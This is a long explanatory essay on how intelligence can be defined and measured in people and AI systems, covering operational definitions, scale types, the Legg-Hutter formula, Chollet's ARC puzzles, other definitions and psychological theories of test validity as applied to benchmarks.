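In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring was in much the same position as Regnault. He begins *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* by observing that people differ greatly on an intelligence test, that they can't change their scores very much on a second attempt however hard they try, and that a different test shows approximately the same differences between them. So the tests were fairly consistent, although there was no accepted theory of what they measured.

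Boring proposed defining measurable intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test. Chen points out that Boring admitted the definition was narrow and meant it to last only until further observation allowed scientists to extend it. Boring's definition is an early example of an operational definition, which defines a property by the procedure used to measure it. In the best-known statement of this idea, Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

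Bridgman had a practical reason to think about this. He created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before, and every existing pressure gauge broke down. He had to invent new gauges, and then ask whether they measured the same thing as the old ones. The same question applies even to length. We measure a table with a ruler but the distance to the moon by timing light, and Bridgman held that these are, strictly, two different concepts of length.

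The standard objection to this view is that every new test defines a new property. If a publisher replaces ten questions in an intelligence test, the old and new versions no longer measure the same thing, because they are two different procedures. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature. Another philosopher, Donald Gillies, emphasized that under this view a measurement method could never be wrong. If someone measured the strength of people's grip and called it an intelligence test, it would be a perfect test of intelligence as they defined it. Boring also has to say which tests count as tests of intelligence, which is like Norton's question about the clock and the teapot.

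Chen reports that average IQ scores have risen by roughly 5 to 25 points per generation, a trend called the Flynn effect, and that many scholars doubt that intelligence rose as much. If intelligence were just whatever IQ tests measure, their doubt would make no sense. They must be judging the tests by some other idea of intelligence, however vague.

Bridgman did allow scientists to use one name for two procedures if the results match wherever both procedures work. Astronomers can check light signals against rulers over short distances before relying on them for the moon. This would be a useful rule for AI benchmarks, which developers replace once models score near the maximum, much as Bridgman replaced his gauges. A harder benchmark should at least rank weaker models in the same order as the old one did. Even then, matching numbers are not enough to justify a shared name. *Operationism again*,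 a commentary on Bridgman's ideas, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37.

Boring's definition is more defensible as a temporary tool. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists actually used operational definitions this way, to specify which evidence they would accept for now, and expected to revise them. But Boring's definition was reasonable because people's results on different tests agreed, and this may not hold for machines.

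### How well do intelligence tests measure up?

In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) denied that an intelligence test is a measure like a ruler or a pair of scales. He argued that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether they are measuring soldiers, bricks or molecules of chlorine. An IQ test, by contrast, gives no result for an infant or a dog, because neither can take it.

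A machine can get a score on an IQ test, but the score may not mean what it would for a person. Chen notes that researchers have built AI systems specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and such a system might be useless at anything else. Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, can also raise a language model's score. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance between two groups if it measures the same thing in the same way in both, and there is little reason to assume this for people and machines.

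Physical measurements can depend on circumstances too. A metal ruler gets longer when it warms up, and a moving clock runs slow compared with one at rest. Physicists can correct for both effects because they have equations for them, but nobody has an equation for how many points a model gained because it had seen similar questions before.

Different tests also agree less well for machines, as Dhar and colleagues found when they compared ARC-AGI with LMArena. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) calls AI evaluation "a sort of wild-west" of practices that nobody can properly compare, which is close to what Halley said about thermometers. Perrier wants AI researchers to define what they measure, state what kind of scale they use and adopt common standards, as physicists did. This is harder in AI because a developer may update a model between two tests,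 and the same model can do well in one setting and badly in another.

Temperature has another advantage over intelligence because laws relate it to other quantities. If we seal a gas in a rigid container and know its pressure at one temperature, we can calculate its pressure at another. Chen reports that Carnap considered temperature very fruitful because it appears in many important laws. Carnap added that psychologists had used tests to define some quantities exactly, but abandoned them after finding no laws that connected them to anything else.

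IQ has done better than that, since it predicts how well people do at school, among other things. Chen cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) that found a correlation of 0.43 between IQ and skill at complex problem-solving. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would mean none. IQ therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in problem-solving skill (0.43² ≈ 0.18), which is useful but much less precise than a gas law.

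### Could one system be twice as intelligent as another?

A score can be informative without supporting every kind of arithmetic. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens, a student of Boring's, sorted scales into four types. The simplest is a nominal scale, which only puts things into classes, like the numbers on bus routes. The other three can rank things:

| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | How we may change the numbers |
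|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | Any way that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | Temperature in °C | Multiply by a positive number, and add a constant |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Length in metres | Multiply by a positive number |

The last column shows why 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 °F and 86 °F, and 140 is only about 1.6 times 86. The ratio changes because both scales put zero at a convenient point rather than at absolute zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful. In kelvins the temperatures are about 333 and 303, so 60 °C is about 10% hotter than 30 °C.

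Calling something "twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale, and IQ is not one. Test makers usually set the human average at 100 and one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) at 15 points. An IQ of 130 therefore describes someone's position relative to other people, two standard deviations above average. It doesn't mean they have 30% more of something than the average person. Chen adds that a rise from 50 to 55 might be a big improvement for an AI system even though it looks small on a human scale.

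Psychologists also have more sophisticated methods. One is the Rasch model, which treats the chance of answering a question correctly as a contest between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Suppose Anna's ability is 2, Ben's is 1 and the question's difficulty is 0. The model then gives Anna an 88% chance of answering correctly and Ben a 73% chance. If we add 10 to both abilities and to the difficulty, the chances stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. But Anna's ability is now 12 and Ben's is 11, so she no longer appears to have twice as much. The most we can say is that Anna's odds of success are about 2.7 times Ben's on every question that fits the model.

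Some critics doubt that these scores even form an interval scale. Joel Michell argues that psychologists have assumed that mental abilities are quantities without seriously testing it. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that a model like Rasch's can fail to fit people's answers, so a good fit is indirect evidence for the assumption. That seems right, but a good fit doesn't show what ability the questions measure.

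Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right. If one model gets 80 out of 100 right and another gets 40, the first score is twice the second. If we add 100 easy questions that both models get right, the totals become 180 and 140, and the ratio falls to about 1.3, though neither model has changed.

One measure of AI does have a proper unit. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but that doesn't mean a model with the longer horizon is twice as intelligent. One two-hour task may be just two easy one-hour tasks in a row, while another may need an idea that most people would never have.

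### The comparison with flight

In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, instead compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to early flying machines. AGI means AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Suppose one machine glides for 100 metres and crashes, and the next year's machine glides for 180 metres. Later ones fly for almost a minute, then for five minutes without steering, and then for nearly an hour under control. People could argue at length about which machine was the first that could really fly, but today the argument would seem silly. Sohl-Dickstein expects the same to happen with AGI, and he calls its definition "almost an irrelevant question".

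We can see that AI is progressing rapidly even though nobody has defined intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein showed METR's results, in which time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

However, the progress of aircraft was obvious partly because people could already measure distance with tape measures and duration with watches, and could see whether a machine had crashed. A definition also mattered for some purposes. Two Frenchmen flew over Paris for about 25 minutes in a hot-air balloon in 1783, so the Wright brothers were first in 1903 only if "flight" means something like controlled, powered, heavier-than-air flight. It is also unclear whether a balloon that stays up for days flies better than a fast plane that must land after an hour. Asking which of two AI systems is more intelligent raises the same problem when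 one is better at mathematics and the other is better at planning.

An audience member asked Sohl-Dickstein whether benchmarks might miss what people care about. He answered that progress was not limited to particular benchmarks, and that anyone who insists something is missing but can't quantify it has a high burden of proof. Improvement on many different tests is good evidence that models are becoming more capable, but weaker evidence that the tests measure a single quantity. A child's height and vocabulary, for example, increase together for years but are different things.

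John Vastola (2025), in a blog post also called *What is intelligence?*, finds the flight comparison reasonable but still wants a working definition, because trying to write one makes people clearer about what they are looking for. Vastola says the definition has to be useful but need not be perfectly precise. This fits the history of flight, since engineers who wanted a better aircraft had to decide whether "better" meant faster, safer or easier to steer.

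### One quantity or several

The comparison with time and temperature shows that people can measure something before they can say what it is. But a good instrument wasn't enough. Physicists also needed rules for comparing cases, instruments that agreed with each other, and eventually laws. Intelligence tests for people have some of this, since their scores are stable and different tests give similar rankings. AI benchmarks have much less, and evidence that a test works for people doesn't show that it works for machines.

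Better instruments may also show that a familiar word covers more than one quantity. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. This meant that heat and temperature, which people had often treated as one thing, were different. Thermometers helped reveal the difference, but no thermometer could have measured both. Intelligence may turn out to be one quantity, as temperature did, or several that people have treated as one, as they did with heat and temperature. We can't tell which from the history of physics.

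## Can a mathematical definition settle the matter?

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula that gives a single number. If they are right, we could in principle find out whether a crow is more intelligent than a chess program by calculating the number for each and comparing them.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

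Each time an agent acts, its environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer version of Legg and Hutter's paper, gives the example of a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it wins both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but this isn't very restrictive, because different environments reward different things, much as an owner can use treats to teach a dog many tricks.

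The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its intelligence.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance, like the coin game.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total can't exceed 1.
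- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity in this sense, because a short program can print it. A random string of a trillion digits almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

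Legg and Hutter need weights because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and answers 10 is marked correct, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments carry most of the weight.

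The formula ranks some agents as most people would. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn a lot of reward at chess. But chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly almost everywhere else. It would score lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation. A program that looks two steps ahead would score higher still. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb up for no reward and earn a much larger one on the way down. The basic program considers only the next reward, so it usually rests, while the one that looks ahead climbs.

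On this definition, planning raises an agent's score wherever it helps, but it isn't a condition for intelligence. The same is true of reasoning and learning. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, so a lookup table like Block's would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

### How the ranking can flip

Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game with a complexity of 2 bits and a maze with a complexity of 5 bits. Real environments would need much longer programs. Agent A earns 0.9 in the coin game and 0.2 in the maze, while agent B earns 0.3 and 1.0.

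| | Coin game | Maze | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 | |
| Agent A | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Agent B | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 0.03125 × 1.0 = 0.031 | 0.106 |

A is more than twice as intelligent as B, even though B earns more reward in total. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which theorists call the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in command for mazes, the program for the maze might take 2 bits and the one for the coin game 5. A would then score 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.078, and B would score 0.03125 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.259. B's score is now more than three times A's, though neither agent has changed.

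Switching machines never adds more to K than the length of a translation program, because any general-purpose computer can use such a program to imitate any other. A few extra bits hardly matter to the length of a million-bit program, but K is an exponent in the formula, so even the three-bit change in this example makes one weight eight times larger and the other eight times smaller.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example, an environment where the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", where it never gets any. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

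In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the environment behaves normally as long as the agent does what a chosen program would do, and sends the agent to hell the first time it does anything else. On a reference machine that gives this environment enough weight, the chosen program scores almost as high as any agent can, even if it is a program that does nothing. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on a different one. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

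Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2006 that the ranking could depend on the machine. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected switching between them to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which can deal with many kinds of environment. *Universal Intelligence* adds that natural choices of machine don't much affect the ranking of simple agents like the table-keeping program.

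These replies have some force. Leike and Hutter designed their machines to produce absurd results, and they agree that such machines are unnatural. No ordinary programming language would give a very high intelligence score to an agent that does nothing. But nobody has worked out what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to answer this by looking at how easily different machines can imitate each other, but the problem turned out to have no solution when posed this way. We could instead require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard.

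We also can't avoid the problem by looking for an agent that outscores another on every computer. An agent would score higher whatever the weights were if it did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when the sum includes all the environments they consider, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards what it does and punishes the alternative. Lord Kelvin found a definition of temperature that doesn't depend on mercury, alcohol or air, but nobody has yet found a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that doesn't depend on the choice of computer.

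### A number that nobody can calculate

Even after choosing a machine, we can't calculate the score, because no method can find K for every environment. To know that a program is the shortest, we have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of them may run for a very long time, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence to randomness. A sequence of digits is random, roughly speaking, if it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many common ones. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, a sequence with a regular pattern could be constructed to pass them all and would count as random. This is a good reason to reject Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever the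 tests test. However, statisticians have useful tests of randomness, so the comparison is more convincing if Legg and Hutter's definition leads to useful tests of intelligence.

One way to build such a test is to replace K with a measure that can be calculated because it takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo used a measure of this kind in the C-Test, in which people continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. *Universal Intelligence* reports that people's results were intuitively reasonable, but objects that test takers only make predictions and never have to act and then deal with the consequences.

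A better approximation wouldn't help if the weights are wrong. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Simple environments needn't matter most when we compare agents, even if Occam's razor may be a good guide to what an agent should believe. We might care more about how agents perform in complicated environments, or in the one we live in. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), some agents would do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. A passenger would be wise to choose Google's self-driving system over AIXI, even though Google's would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

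### Chollet's definition: efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects a single scale for all possible agents. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but can't survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialized in a similar way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore measures intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls a scope, and recommends using tasks that people can learn.

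Chollet also thinks it is a mistake to measure skill alone, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. OpenAI's program Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When the public was allowed to play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. Chollet argues that with unlimited data, even a program that looks up the most similar situation in its records and repeats what worked there could master any video game.

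When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because people aren't born knowing chess and must use more general abilities to learn it. We can't make the same inference about a machine without knowing how it got its skill.

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. For a single task, the formula is roughly:

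value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over every task in the scope. It also allows for different courses of training, weighted by how likely each is, and a course that doesn't bring the system up to the required level of skill adds nothing. To define the other terms, Chollet takes the shortest program that performs the task well enough and asks where the information in it could come from:

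- Priors are the share of this information that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the system hasn't yet absorbed, as a share of the same total. If a slow learner misses a lesson and has to hear it again, the lesson counts twice.
- Generalization difficulty is the share that would still be missing if we had both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is high when the test requires something quite different from the training.

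Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. Two learners each start with 10 of those bits, and the training examples can supply another 30. The remaining 60 bits make the generalization difficulty 0.6. The fast learner takes in each example the first time, so its priors are 0.1 and its experience is 0.3. If we set value and skill to 1, it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The slow learner needs so much repetition that its experience adds up to 1.1, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. Both end up equally skilled, but the fast learner is three times as intelligent at this task. A program that started with the entire solution would have a generalization difficulty of 0, so it would score 0 however well it performed.

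Chollet's definition accounts for skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training, but it shares the problems of Legg and Hutter's formula. He measures information by the length of the shortest program, so his terms also depend on a reference machine, and nobody can calculate them exactly. He acknowledges that the value of each task is subjective, so two people who agreed on every other number could still rank two systems differently because one cared more about music and the other about navigation.

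### The ARC puzzles

Chollet put his definition into practice by creating a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which was the first version of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one, and in another, a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to apply the rule to it, choosing the size of the answer grid and the color of every cell. There are ten colors, and a grid can be as large as 30 by 30. The test-taker has three attempts, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

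The original set has 1,000 puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for evaluation. Chollet kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private so that developers couldn't solve them in advance and build in the answers. The puzzles don't use language or pictures of real things, and are meant to require only knowledge that people may be born with, such as the ideas that hidden objects still exist and that some things act to achieve goals, and basic concepts of number and shape. Three people with high IQs worked on the puzzles separately, and every puzzle could be solved by at least one of them.

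A system's score is the fraction of the puzzles it solves, which leaves out most of the formula:

| Term in the formula | What ARC does about it |
|---|---|
| Skill | Measures it, by counting solved puzzles |
| Priors | Lists the knowledge that the puzzles assume, but doesn't measure what a system already knows |
| Experience | Gives everyone the same few examples, but doesn't measure how much information a system gets from them or from earlier training |
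| Generalization difficulty | Uses unfamiliar puzzles, but doesn't put a number on how unfamiliar they are |
| Value of each task | Counts all puzzles equally |
| Likelihood of each course of training | Uses one fixed set of examples per puzzle |

ARC measures skill, though at tasks that Chollet chose because he thought the skill would be hard to gain through practice. If two systems each solve half the puzzles, they get the same score, even if one of them has practiced on a million similar grids. By Chollet's definition, the one with less practice is probably more intelligent.

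Chollet acknowledged that ARC doesn't quantify generalization, that it might be wrong about which knowledge is innate, and that nobody had yet shown that its scores predict anything else. He suggested an alternative that would let test-takers keep requesting new examples of a puzzle and getting feedback on their answers. Their score would depend on how much feedback they needed before they could solve the puzzle reliably. This would be closer to his definition because it would measure how efficiently test-takers learned, as well as whether they succeeded.

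### Wang's definition: coping without enough knowledge or time

Wang has defined intelligence since 1995 as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient if the system doesn't already have a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. Resources are insufficient if it has such a procedure but can't carry it out, usually because there isn't enough time. A doctor in an emergency may face both problems when the symptoms are unfamiliar and there are only a few minutes to decide what to do.

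Wang turns this into three requirements. An intelligent system must be finite, with limited speed and memory that it has to manage. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. And it must be open, which means nobody restricts what it may have to deal with, including information that contradicts what it believes.

Adaptation means using past experience to deal with new situations. It has to happen within the system's own lifetime, so the evolution of a species doesn't count. Adaptation doesn't have to succeed. Someone who learns the bus timetable and misses the bus after the company changes it has still adapted, because it was reasonable to expect the old times. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an instinct or an ordinary computer program. A fixed ability can work better than intelligence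 if the environment rarely changes.

Legg and Hutter object to including limited resources in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, which Wang doesn't do. The rat would have to manage with limited time and memory, as people do, so by Wang's definition it could be intelligent too.

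The real disagreement is about a machine with unlimited computing power that solves every problem by trying all the possibilities. AIXI works in much this way, and it is the most intelligent agent possible according to Legg and Hutter's formula. Wang replies that people don't usually regard exhaustive search as an intelligent way to solve a problem. The two definitions differ over whether intelligence is about getting good results or about getting them when it is impossible to try every possibility. Wang's definition has the advantage of describing the situation every real person and machine is in. But it doesn't include a formula for measuring intelligence, so it is less useful for deciding which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent.

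### Ng's definition: producing more of the same kind

A more recent and less demanding proposal, Ng's *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more of them. Ng thinks Legg and Hutter's definition suits agents that pursue rewards but not programs that generate images, which often have no clear environment or goal.

The mathematical version uses a set of judges, who can be people or programs. Each judge gives every item a score from 0 to 1, and a scoring rule combines that judge's scores into one for the original examples and one for the new ones. The system is "ε-intelligent" at the concept if no judge's two combined scores differ by more than ε (epsilon). Suppose three judges rate how much pictures look like the work of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Their average scores are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85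 respectively for the genuine pictures, and 0.88, 0.85 and 0.84 for ChatGPT's imitations. The largest gap is 0.10, so ChatGPT is 0.1-intelligent at Ghibli-style pictures, but not 0.05-intelligent.

By this definition, a system can be intelligent without being able to learn. Ng's example is a language model that always answers a certain kind of problem correctly but can no longer change. Ng regards learning efficiency, which Chollet measures, as important but separate. The definition also treats intelligence as specific to a concept. Pigeons can't write software, but after 15 to 30 days of training they could classify images of breast tissue as cancerous or not with up to 95% accuracy, so by this definition they are intelligent at that task.

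The definition is too generous, however. A photocopier that receives ten Ghibli pictures and prints the same ten has a gap of exactly 0, because any judge would be scoring identical pictures. By this definition, it would be perfectly intelligent at Ghibli-style pictures. Ng accepts that systems based on memorization can qualify, but few people would call a photocopier intelligent. Requiring the new examples to be original would exclude it, but we would then need to say how original. The result also depends on the judges, since a child might not notice a difference that is obvious to an animator. Legg and Hutter's result depends on the reference machine in much the same way.

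### Three test cases

The four definitions give different verdicts on a chess engine that never learns, a newborn baby, and a language model that has read an enormous amount but is slow to learn anything new:

| | Chess engine | Newborn | Well-read slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Depends on how soon the rewards come | High where its knowledge helps, lower elsewhere |
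| Chollet | None, or almost none | Potentially high | Low |
| Wang | Not intelligent | Intelligent | Intelligent if it keeps adapting as it works |
| Ng | Intelligent at chess | Low for most concepts | Intelligent at many concepts |

These are applications of the definitions, not measurements, and some are debatable. For example, Chollet would compare a baby with another system only on tasks both can learn, and only once they reach the same level of skill.

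The newborn is a difficult case because it can do very little now but will learn a great deal. *Universal Intelligence* says that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time scale. An adult can solve many problems immediately, but often because of experience. An agent with unlimited time may not need much intelligence, because it can keep trying things at random. Legg and Hutter's formula counts all the reward an agent will ever get in an environment, so a baby's score includes what it earns after growing up. But the baby would do badly in an environment that gave out most of its reward in the first hour.

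People could agree on every fact about the well-read model and still disagree about its intelligence. Someone who wants answers to medical questions may not care how many books it needed to read, while someone who wants it to investigate a new disease will care how quickly it can learn. A formula can make either idea of intelligence precise, but people still have to choose which one to use.

Even if everyone agreed to use Chollet's definition, it would be hard to apply. Suppose a model solves a puzzle after seeing three examples. It has learned remarkably quickly if it has never come across anything similar, but if its training data contained ten thousand similar puzzles, it may have learned almost nothing from the three examples. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much of the solution was already in the model, which the puzzle score doesn't measure.

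## When does a test score show an ability?

A model's score on a puzzle test doesn't show how it found the answers. Employers have the same problem with job applicants, since someone who does well on a logic test may be good at logic or may have practiced with a book of similar tests. In the early 1950s, a committee of American psychologists tried to decide what publishers should find out about a test before selling it. Two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, then explained how a score could be evidence of something nobody can observe.

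### A web of predictions

Sometimes a tester doesn't need to know what a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention an employer who gives workers a block-handling test. The employer doesn't care whether the workers can handle blocks, only whether the score predicts something useful. The difficulty starts when someone claims that a test measures a trait.

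"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" uses an imaginary test, X, as its main example. Students' scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the test's publisher claims only that X predicts sweaty palms, that correlation is enough evidence. But if the publisher claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

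To choose between these explanations, we work out what else would be true if X measured anxiety. Anxious students should seem tense to the people they live with, think less clearly after a painful electric shock, and score high on an established anxiety scale. In the example, X's correlations with these three measures are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.68. If X measured ambition, scores should also be related to students' social class and career aims, and they aren't. Together, these results make it reasonable to believe that X measures anxiety.

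Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to behaviour and to other constructs a *nomological network*. On their view, to say what anxiety is, we have to state the laws in which it occurs, so we won't know precisely what it is until we know them all. This view allows researchers to measure intelligence without defining it first, as long as they have some predictions that could turn out to be false. They can add more as they learn. But a failed prediction doesn't show what went wrong. If two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault could be in either test or in the theory.

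People can come to trust a test more than the judgments that first gave them reason to trust it. Psychologists valued Binet's test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for another explanation, such as poor study skills. People came to trust thermometers over their own sense of hot and cold in a similar way. The same could happen with an AI benchmark, but it would need a long record of successful predictions before anyone should believe it over users who find a high-scoring model useless.

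Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on a test's validity. Suppose a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which has nothing to do with creativity as the testers define it. Then at least 16% of the variation in scores (0.40²) reflects something irrelevant. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then perhaps between 36% (0.60²) and 84% of the variation reflects creativity.

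Their discussion of coaching is especially relevant to AI, because developers coach their models constantly. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. When a new model does better on a reasoning benchmark, we should check whether it also does better at reasoning tasks that its developers didn't prepare it for.

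### Valid tests and valid interpretations

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that only an interpretation of test scores can be valid, not the test itself. For example, a spelling test may be good evidence that a child can spell but poor evidence that the child is clever. He had earlier written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". The testing profession's official standards similarly define validity by how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a particular use, according to *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021).

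Messick describes two main ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may leave out an important part of the construct, or the scores may partly depend on something irrelevant. Irrelevant factors can make a test too hard, as when a science exam uses such difficult language that poor readers fail. They can also make it too easy, as when a musician in a sight-reading test gets a piece they have already practised. Contamination gives a model the same advantage as the musician.

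Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. The ability to explain mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct they called "mathematical power". Two people can therefore agree about what influences a score but disagree about whether the test is biased.

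In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A bathroom scale is valid because weight exists and heavier people compress the spring further. Correlations alone can't establish validity, since even a child's height is correlated with vocabulary. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

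For a benchmark that is supposed to measure reasoning, the three views have different requirements:

| View | A score shows reasoning if... | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | It fits a web of predictions about reasoning | Test predictions that would fail if the score reflected memory or reading skill |
| Messick | Evidence supports this interpretation for a stated use | State the claim, then check whether the questions are too narrow or reward something irrelevant |
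| Borsboom and colleagues | The model can reason, and differences in this ability cause differences in scores | Study how models produce their answers |

Block's lookup table is a difficult case for anyone who relies on predictions about answers, because all of those predictions would come true. If reasoning is an inner process, Borsboom's definition implies that the table's score doesn't measure reasoning. But Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers, so their network could include predictions about that process. In practice, the two approaches may lead to much of the same research.

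Borsboom's and Messick's views differ more over intelligence in general. If models have many separate skills and no single property that could be called intelligence, then on Borsboom's view no test can be a valid measure of a machine's intelligence. On Messick's view, a test's scores could still support a narrower interpretation, such as that high-scoring models make fewer mistakes in company accounts. That is enough for someone choosing a model for a job, but anyone who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent needs something closer to Borsboom's standard.

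Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Messick's approach to AI. On its own, they argue, a score tells us at most how well a model would do on more questions of the same kind. Even this requires a large enough set of questions, drawn independently from the same source, and a model whose developers didn't use them to build it. Larger conclusions need further assumptions:

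M(F) ∧ A → I

Researchers should state the inference (I) they want to draw from the measured performance of a set of models (M(F)), list the assumptions (A) it needs, look for evidence on both sides, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

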